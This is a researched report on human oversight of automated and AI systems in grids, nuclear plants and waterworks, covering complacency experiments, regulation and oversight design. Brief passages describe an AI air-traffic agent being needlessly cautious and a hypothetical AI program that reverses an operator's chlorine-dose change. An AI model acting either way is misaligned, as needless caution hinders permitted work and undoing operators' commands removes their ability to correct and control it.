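The best-known experiment on missed failures used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments that tested 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described one of these experiments, which tested 24 adults.

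Each participant kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected pointers that drifted. Sixteen of these faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

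After about twenty minutes, participants whose automation varied caught about 82% of the faults that the computer missed, while those whose automation was steady caught about 33%. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic correction to imitate a total breakdown. The participants who were used to steady automation improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

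Among the people with steady automation, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults every ten minutes or seven. A computer that misses seven faults out of sixteen is bad, so good automation can't be the reason they stopped checking. The researchers' explanation is that people form an opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop revising it.

In the other experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Participants then caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The lapses therefore seem to come from divided attention, because people look where they have something to do. This result may not hold for a control room worker who does nothing except watch for a whole shift, because the sessions lasted only thirty minutes, about as long as Mackworth's volunteers stayed at their best.

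The participants did not do the job professionally and nobody's safety depended on them, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can do more or less of a job, and researchers call how much it does the degree of automation. On a grid, for instance, a program might list the overloaded lines, work out why they are overloaded, propose which breakers to open, or open them itself. Many researchers expect a high degree of automation to help while the automation works and to hurt when it fails, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

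In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea with their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment by degree and correlated that ranking with measures of how people did. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

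| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 | 12 |

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing a situation to also choosing what to do. In the six experiments that covered both kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although few of the six measured the latter. People who still have to choose the action apparently stay better prepared to act without the automation.

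These correlations measure how consistently performance fell, not by how much, so a small drop in every experiment would produce the same correlation as a large one. Three of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed no effect, and two of the eleven on awareness showed the opposite effect. Most of the participants were students.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Researchers who work with real control-room crews doubt that the trade-off applies to those crews. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four older studies conducted in full nuclear plant simulators, three from the Halden project in Norway and one from the French utility EDF.

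In the 2009 Halden study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be following. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

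Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of a 1998 study raised doubts about the concept of degree of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, and the reanalysis tried to confirm the sorting by counting which automatic devices were active and for how long. It could produce almost any ranking, depending on the counting method. The researcher decides what counts as more automation in a laboratory task, but a real plant runs a mixture of interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences that changes by the minute.

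The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the French study, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on how people handled failures, their awareness or their workload. This is weak evidence because the study was small and people worked alone instead of in crews. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers, but the talk's summary table lists them as licensed operators.

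The Norwegian study did use licensed operators, who worked with four versions of the software, from manual to highly automated. Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable difference in response time or task performance. Situation awareness was slightly better with more automation, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. But the operators rated themselves as more out of the loop when the software did more.

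Jamieson and Skraaning also compared these results with four earlier studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and military staff. Three of them measured awareness, and none of the three found that it depended on the degree of automation. In a later journal article on the Norwegian study, they wrote that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### The reply, and what is still in dispute

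Wickens and colleagues answered that the Norwegian study had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong instructions. In the study's failure scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close, much as at Three Mile Island, but the procedure software kept working and helped the operators deal with the valve.

They also objected that the awareness test asked operators which plant readings mattered most at a given moment, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that the study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures, and that with only eight crews in each condition, a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the awareness test in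 their talk, noting that it had responded to other changes in the scenarios and that similar methods had found expected effects in the same laboratory.

Researchers then debated what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define the term either so narrowly or so broadly that their models explain little, and they described three aviation events that a narrow definition leaves out. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou adds that the concept gets harder to apply as the system is defined more broadly, and favours letting several definitions coexist. The definition matters in practice. In 2003, MISO's estimator had the wrong map, so the software worked but its answers were useless, which could be called either an automation failure or a clerical one.

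The objection about the valve is the most persuasive, but it also limits what the lumberjack model can be used for. The nuclear studies give no reason to fear that more automation makes crews perform worse when equipment breaks and the software is sound. They hardly tested the danger that Fowler describes, in which the program itself is wrong, so they provide little reassurance about it. Nuclear evidence also supports part of the trade-off. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their workload, but lowered their situation awareness.

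Even when they test professionals, researchers have to make the automation wrong often to collect enough errors. The simulated medical adviser in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) was right 75% of the time, a level also used in earlier experiments but far too low for a utility to accept in a protection system. A real operator may see one error in a career. Laboratory studies could therefore understate how often people miss errors, because participants are regularly reminded that the machine is fallible. They could also overstate it, because participants lack a crew, years of training and real stakes.

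Repeating the same tasks with novices and experts is one way to narrow the gap. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. It reported that the operator tests further validated its findings. This supports using novices to study routine tasks, but it does not show that novices and experts react alike when automation misleads them.

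### People who supervise AI

Most of this research concerns automation that follows fixed rules, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with AI. In a randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked annotations. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. Effort matters for control rooms because a design favours acceptance if an operator can accept a switching plan with one click but has to write a new plan to reject it.

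Experienced people can catch an AI system's mistakes when they can see what it is reacting to. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, directed simulated aircraft. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. Controllers noticed that Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that speed, closing five nautical miles takes 25 minutes, so the slower aircraft hardly mattered. The controllers could tell that Hawk was being too cautious because they do the same job. The researchers collected the controllers' comments but did not count how many of the agents' mistakes they missed.

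*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison, using a chemical plant simulator. Each of the 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, used one of four sets of tools. The simplest was an ordinary alarm system, to which the others successively added filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser. In the hardest scenario, the cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen and the reactor began to overheat. Operators couldn't repair the cooling from the control room, so they had to keep the plant running safely for 18 minutes, until a colleague on site was assumed to have fixed it.

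Amazu and colleagues examined measures of operators' behaviour, such as how soon they switched to manual control and how many alarms and screens they dealt with, and found that some helped to predict whether the operators would succeed. A plant could record these measures without attaching sensors to anybody. Earlier work in a simulated control room found that AI support improved people's performance and eased their workload, but could reduce their awareness as they came to depend on it.

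Power grids offer less to study so far, because AI decision support in grid control rooms was "still in its infancy", according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). GridOptions, one of the first tools in service, gives operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines during the next 24 hours and lets them choose. Judged by the meta-analysis, this design is cautious because operators still practise choosing. But they may not think of a plan that is missing from the list.

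People also reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much. It also warns that studies of hired online workers judging unfamiliar subjects reveal little about how experts use AI in their own work. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be there on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. If the automation ran the process better than the operators did, their distrust made the plant less safe.

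### What explanations, confidence scores, forced checks and training change

People can miss an AI's mistakes even when it explains its answers, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether these were right or wrong. With explanations, the person and AI together were no more accurate than when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

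Displays that show what automation is doing have a better record, though not for every kind of automation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits when the displays showed the work of automation that controls individual components. They could not reproduce the benefit in another experiment, where the automation carried out steps of a procedure. They therefore warn against assuming that the benefit extends to automation that behaves like an agent, the kind companies are now adding.

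Confidence scores can help people judge when to trust a system without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate. They knew too little to do better when the AI was unsure. A grid operator who can phone for more information could do better, provided the score is low when the program is wrong.

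Forcing people to think first reduces blind acceptance of AI suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on choices about food. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, which is a practical problem because busy staff look for ways around steps that annoy them.

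The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, so telling people to be careful probably does little. But Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found in *Misuse of automated decision aids* that trainees checked an aid's diagnoses more thoroughly after they had experienced it being wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work in which people who understood an AI system's strengths and weaknesses got better results with it, though the system was no more accurate. Learning where a particular system fails therefore looks more useful than general warnings, as long as its next failure resembles the earlier ones.

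### When a monitor adds safety, and when a monitor takes the blame

Catching errors is only half of a monitor's effect, because a monitor can also overrule decisions that were right. The balance for each decision is:

benefit = p × d × M − (1 − p) × f × U

Here p is the share of the automation's decisions that are wrong, and d is the share of those errors that the person catches. Each error that gets through does harm M. The person also overrules a share f of the correct decisions, and each time they do, it causes harm U.

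Suppose a person catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 0.5% of correct decisions. The table uses these invented figures for a million decisions.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct decisions overruled | Overruled for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60,000 | 4,500 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 4,950 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 4,995 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |

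A person who greatly helps poor automation may get in the way of good automation. In the bottom row, the monitor is worth having only if an error that gets through does at least 83 times as much harm as a needless intervention. This threshold is easy to meet if the error could black out a region and the intervention wastes an hour of fuel, but harder if every intervention is also risky, like a sudden stop on a busy road.

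The table assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare errors become. The experiments give good reason to expect that share to fall as errors become rarer, if the monitor has other work and the automation behaves steadily. If it falls to 5% in the bottom row, the person catches five errors and overrules a thousand correct decisions for each error caught. A person with separate evidence can avoid this problem, because a call from a repair crew, for example, exposes an error without making anyone more suspicious of correct decisions. People who still do the job regularly can also avoid it, as the air traffic controllers did when they recognised Hawk's mistake.

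Companies may keep a human monitor even when these conditions are missing, so that somebody appears to be in charge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash. Bainbridge had described the job much earlier as very boring and very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or keep the abilities it requires.

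In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber for not adequately guarding against complacency among its operators. The company had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

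The driver was at fault, since she would probably have had time to brake if she had been paying attention. But Uber put her alone in a car that usually drove itself correctly and expected her to stay ready for the times it didn't, even though the research on complacency was by then 25 years old.

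## What do laws and regulators require?

Uber was largely free to cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Governments have begun to set rules for power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure on who must watch an automated system and what that person must be able to do. The most detailed rules do not apply yet, and much of the rest is advice.

### Which infrastructure software Europe treats as high-risk

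The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. For infrastructure, it covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, redefines "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency, convenience or service doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

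The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a narrower reading in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system would be high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is an organisation officially designated as critical. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of which systems would qualify.

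| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything directly |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in drinking-water pipes | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |

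The Commission leaves out the outage warning because it only adds to the operator's options, and because a false warning does not cause an outage. This overlooks the chance that the system gives no warning when it should. In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators took the silence of their alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The Commission also reasons that such a warning is only one precaution among several, but so were FirstEnergy's alarms, and the operators relied on them anyway.

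In another draft example, a program that detects anomalies in grid data so that an operator can check them is not high-risk, although it sounds much like the high-risk program in the table. A utility might change how the same software is classified by describing the operator's role differently. If the operator's presence takes the software out of the high-risk class, the Act's oversight duties no longer apply, and nobody has to show that the operator would notice a wrong or missing warning. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, so courts may draw the line elsewhere.

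Driverless taxis are largely outside these duties. The EU regulates cars under separate vehicle laws, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly.

### What designers and users must do

Article 14 of the Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design each one so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build them into the product or specify them for the user to carry out.

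The explanatory page *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the article lists five specific abilities. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced;
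- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Halting in a safe state can take a lot of design work. Suppose a program is moving power away from an overloaded line and has completed three of its five switching steps. Stopping there could leave the grid worse off than finishing, so a button that only freezes the program would not be enough. The designer has to work out which states are safe and how the program can reach one from any step.

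Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. Requiring authority is useful because operators can lack it, or think they do, as Spain's grid operators did on the morning of the Iberian blackout.

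Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, also offers an alternative to constant watching, in which developers should, where appropriate, build in limits that the system cannot override. A program that balances a grid within milliseconds could therefore comply if people set its limits, review its behaviour and can switch it off.

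### When the duties start, and which systems escape them

The European Union postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Lawmakers said they did so because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were delayed. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

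Systems already on the market by the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold later. If a manufacturer sells its first grid-monitoring system in November 2027 and a utility buys forty identical ones in 2029, none of the forty has to meet the Act's requirements. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. That deadline would presumably apply to a city's own water department but not to a private electricity company.

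*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, that such systems might stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and said it gave companies a reason to put risky systems on the market early.

The gap is especially wide for infrastructure, where control equipment can stay in service for decades. The exemption also gives a utility a reason not to improve an old system, because a significant redesign would bring it under the Act. There is a fair argument for exempting equipment already installed, since rebuilding working control systems all at once would be costly and sometimes dangerous. The argument is much weaker for new units of an old model.

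### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The most specific advice on AI in operational technology is the joint guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published in December 2025. The agencies tell infrastructure owners and operators what they "should" do, but the guidance has no legal force of its own.

Under its fourth principle, on oversight and failsafe design, humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which means keeping equipment from harming people or property. The agencies regard AI as another tool people make for that purpose. They want operators and engineers involved in decisions, especially about critical actions. They also urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before an operator notices. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend points where a person must step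 in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

Owners should also know how often the system misses faults, how often it raises false alarms, and the ratio of false alarms to real faults. This is sound advice, given that the Washington Metro's controllers received thousands of track circuit alarms a week, most of which needed no action. The agencies recommend keeping logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can later tell who or what gave a command.

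When the AI fails, it should not disrupt critical operations. Staff need a way to bypass or replace it, and their emergency procedures have to cover the new kinds of failure it brings. In the guidance, the agencies also recommend setting thresholds in advance at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

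The agencies are strictest in a table of risks under the first principle, where they write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reason is reliability, since a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. Better models could weaken this argument, which is the engineering reading of Fowler's warning. The agencies also recognise that false information can mislead a human decision-maker, so restricting a language model to giving advice, like the alarm assistants now entering control rooms, reduces the danger without removing it.

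The guidance comes closest to Fowler's view in a passage on training. The agencies suggest teaching staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, such as human senses, vibration and temperature sensors, and voltage readings. Fowler would probably object to counting human senses as sensors. But an operator who walks to a pump and hears it grinding has evidence that did not pass through the software, which is a good reason to send someone there whether or not one accepts Zubiri's philosophy.

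### Grid and nuclear control rooms, and a proposal in California

NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, has mostly treated AI as a new tool under existing rules. According to a NERC white paper, as reported by the American Public Power Association, many people are considering AI for control rooms because running the grid in real time demands ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning from operators. NAES, a company that advises power producers on compliance, recommends that they document their use of AI within their existing controls. It considers this consistent with NERC's emphasis on basic controls and on changing security practices gradually, according to risk.

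The existing rules are binding and contain useful protections. NERC requires certified operators in the control rooms that run the main transmission grid. Since 2018 it has also required a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. A control room that adds AI still has to meet these requirements, but it can do so without anyone testing whether its operators would recognise a bad recommendation from an AI system.

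The rule on presence is stricter in nuclear power, where the NRC's long-standing regulations require a licensed operator at the controls of a power reactor whenever it is running. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work the controls. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC described a scale of autonomy from software that gives a person insights to machines that decide without human intervention, and it expected to scrutinise more autonomous systems more closely. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months, so the staffing rule may change.

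A Californian bill, SB 833, went further than either regulator on AI. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, says the bill would require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out.

Prior approval suits a planned power cut or a change in reservoir releases, where a person has time to ask for more evidence, but a voltage collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal is too fast for manual control. Under a prior-approval rule, a utility would have to keep AI out of fast protection or have someone approve actions without checking them. Keeping AI out might be sensible, since conventional relays already do much of this work, but the rule would then protect people by restricting the software rather than through human judgment.

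### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments agree most readily that a human must decide when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in and in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the United States and China together, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

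The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise broader than the 2024 statement. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers controlled any decision to launch, but machines supplied the warning. A country could comply with the wording of the 2024 statement while an AI system filters the satellite data, estimates how likely an attack is and recommends a response. The president would still decide, perhaps within minutes and without any other evidence. Under the 2022 wording, humans should also be involved in producing the warning, though the three governments did not define how much involvement is enough.

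The 2024 statement is a written political promise with no inspections to enforce it. Outsiders could hardly verify such a promise, because they would need to see how a nuclear power's warning and command software works, which is among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must oversee | What they must be able to do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
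| EU AI Act | Competent, trained people appointed by the system's user | Understand, monitor, override and safely stop the system | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with exemptions for older models |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Operators and engineers | Take part in critical decisions, check outputs, return to non-AI control | No |
| NERC standards | Certified grid operators | Monitor the grid and keep it within limits | Yes, but not written for AI |
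| NRC staffing rule | Licensed reactor operators | Work the reactor's controls | Yes, but not written for AI |
| California's SB 833, as proposed | A person monitoring in real time | Approve actions before the AI carries them out | Not as a bill |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Human decision-makers, not further defined | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Politically, not legally |

### Presence or ability?

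Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act and the Californian proposal require human oversight of AI systems without ensuring that people can provide it. People who monitor reliable automation tend to miss its errors, so such a law may require something that no operator can dependably do. When the system fails, the operator would then be blamed for a faulty design, having broken a duty that was impossible to meet.

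Htin examines the problem with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding whether somebody has been negligent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Somebody who skips a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss. Suppose a utility could spend $2 million a year on independent meter readings for its operators and enough staff to check them, and this would prevent a $10 billion blackout that otherwise has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the utility would be negligent if it didn't spend the money.

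The calculation only works if B, the burden of the precaution, can be estimated. If the precaution is for a person to be attentive enough, nobody can say what B is. It may even be practically infinite, as when a hospital buys an AI system because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, and then expects doctors to check its findings by eye. Htin fears that courts will rely on hindsight and infer carelessness from the accident itself.

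Htin would replace this vague duty with duties that a court can check. A company that uses AI would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train staff for the system's failures. A developer whose system caused unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system after its release and report failures. These changes would move responsibility from the operator to the companies that designed the operator's job, where much of it belonged in the Uber case. The standards defence is the weak point, because a company can document every step of a risk process and still give its operators a screen that doesn't show the fault.

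Regulators can answer that the criticism fits the first draft of the AI Act better than the final law. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for giving little emphasis to overseers' responsibilities. The final law lists the five abilities and requires competence, training, authority and support, so a company that assigns oversight to an untrained person breaks it. Regulators can add that a single law for waterworks, traffic lights and hiring software cannot sensibly prescribe one staffing level or response time. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines to add detail on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has devoted a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

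This answer rebuts the charge that the Act asks only for a person's presence, but it is less convincing on whether the overseer will notice errors. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors a person should catch, how quickly, or how many systems one person may watch. Being aware of automation bias is a weak protection, because instructions alone do little to prevent it. Lawmakers also relaxed a related duty in 2026. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing a particular level. The stricter training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

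Authorities could close much of the gap without a new law. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so an authority could ask a company for evidence from trials in which its operators faced realistic faults, including faults in the AI. Unless the guidelines or technical standards require such trials, many companies will probably offer training records and a stop button instead.

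## How should human oversight be arranged?

For each task, a utility has to work out what a person should check, where the evidence will come from and how much time they have. Even with training and a stop button, operators may not notice a mistake in time.

Suppose a city water utility supplies 300,000 people. It filters river water, adds chlorine to kill germs, and holds the water in a tank for about two hours while the chlorine works, though some of the water passes through in one hour. It then sends out 1,000 litres a second. Hilltop reservoirs hold another twelve hours' supply when full. An AI program sets the chlorine dose, schedules the pumps and sorts the alarms. Pendleton and colleagues warn that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a real utility, the pipes could run dry.

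### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. By their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, that person meets four conditions:

- They have the power to change the system or its effects.
- They know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
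- They have enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out.
- They have fitting intentions, which means that they want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests suitable weight.

Operators lack power when their commands make no lasting difference. An operator might lower the chlorine dose on the screen, only for the AI program to raise it again five minutes later. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) similarly argue that a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect.

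The operator lacks knowledge if they see only the AI program's own estimate of the chlorine level, or if the reading is accurate but they don't know which valve to close.

Even a conscientious person can lose self-control in this sense. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Supervising a waterworks at four in the morning is similarly dull.

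In Walkerton, Ontario, the people running the water supply were unreliable and needed a machine to check them. In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into a town well, and seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. A public inquiry found that for years the operators had added too little chlorine and logged false readings. It also concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak.

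Milder conflicts are more common. A supervisor who has to keep the electricity bill down may be slow to overrule a cheap pumping plan. Sterz and colleagues also point out that paperwork can discourage intervention. Operators who must write a report only when they overrule the program may accept advice they doubt.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, though the law may define responsibility differently. Their account explains why it is unfair to use an operator as a "moral crumple zone", because someone who could not have known about the fault, or could not have acted on it, was not responsible for it.

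In their definition, Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer varies by setting. A bigger difficulty is that the definition applies to one person at a time, while in a control room several people may each meet some of the conditions. In 2003 a crew in Ohio saw a power line touch a tree and the operators could cut load, but no one person had both the knowledge and the power. The water utility can reduce this danger by letting a crew in the field stop a pump without permission from the control room.

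### How much to automate at each stage

To dose water with chlorine, a person or machine has to measure the water, work out what the readings mean, choose a dose and adjust the pump. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes setting the degree of automation separately for four such stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

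Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. At the deciding stage, for example, a program might list the options, recommend one, act unless a person objects within a minute, or act and report afterwards. The utility could automate its sensors completely and still leave every decision to the operator.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge each arrangement first by its effects on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They consider the effects on people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, once a program chooses the chlorine dose, the operator has to judge the program's choices, which takes a different skill from choosing doses.

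For the water utility, the stages could look like this:

| Task | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dosing | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic within limits | Automatic |
| Pump scheduling | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic within limits | Automatic |
| Disagreement between sensors | Sensors and a hand test | Person | Person | Person resets the dose |
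| Contamination alarm | Sensors, samples and phone calls | Program lists possible causes, person weighs them | Program protects the reservoir, person decides on a public warning | Both |
| Restart after a power cut | Sensors and a crew on site | Program suggests an order, person checks it | Person approves each step | Automatic, one step at a time |

People make more of the decisions in the last three rows, where the readings are in doubt. The 2014 meta-analysis is another reason to keep people practised at choosing what to do.

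Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, David Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex plants. A real operator may adjust a valve just to see how the gauges change, which mixes acting with gathering information. This is a good reason not to use the model to predict performance, but it still works as a checklist because a designer who uses it must name who does each job.

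### Matching the mode to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen match full automation and the three positions of human oversight to different kinds of infrastructure work. Besides their assignments for fast electrical failures, service restoration and crises, they put a human on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance. They expect one system to use several modes at once and to switch between them.

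The paper's examples for water cover only robots that inspect pipes, tunnels, dams and similar structures. In these examples, a person watches routine inspections and approves any intervention that could affect safety or service. This focus is understandable because the paper is mainly about AI with a physical body, but it leaves out dosing and pumping, where a mistake could affect every tap in the city.

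Their general scheme has some gaps when applied to those tasks. It would put a person on the loop during steady running, but people who supervise steady automation while doing other work miss most of its errors. For chlorine, fixed limits and a scheduled hand test are likely to catch more problems than telling someone to watch the screen.

The scheme also needs a rule for switching modes. If the AI program decides when a situation has become a crisis, a false picture of the water system will stop it from calling anyone. A source outside the program should therefore also be able to trigger the switch, such as a separate sensor, a phone call or an operator who thinks something looks odd.

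Finally, an operator's approval is not enough for a restart if the operator relies on the program's own map of open valves. That approval checks the decision only against the program's own data, so an error in the map can go unnoticed.

Liu and Xu instead grade AI's authority by risk. AI may decide low-risk matters alone, make proposals under human supervision at moderate risk, and only support a human decision at high risk. This is easy to apply to a surgical robot, one of their examples, but it doesn't account for how quickly some decisions must be made. A pressure surge can burst a water main within seconds, so a relief valve has to open without waiting for a person, however high the risk.

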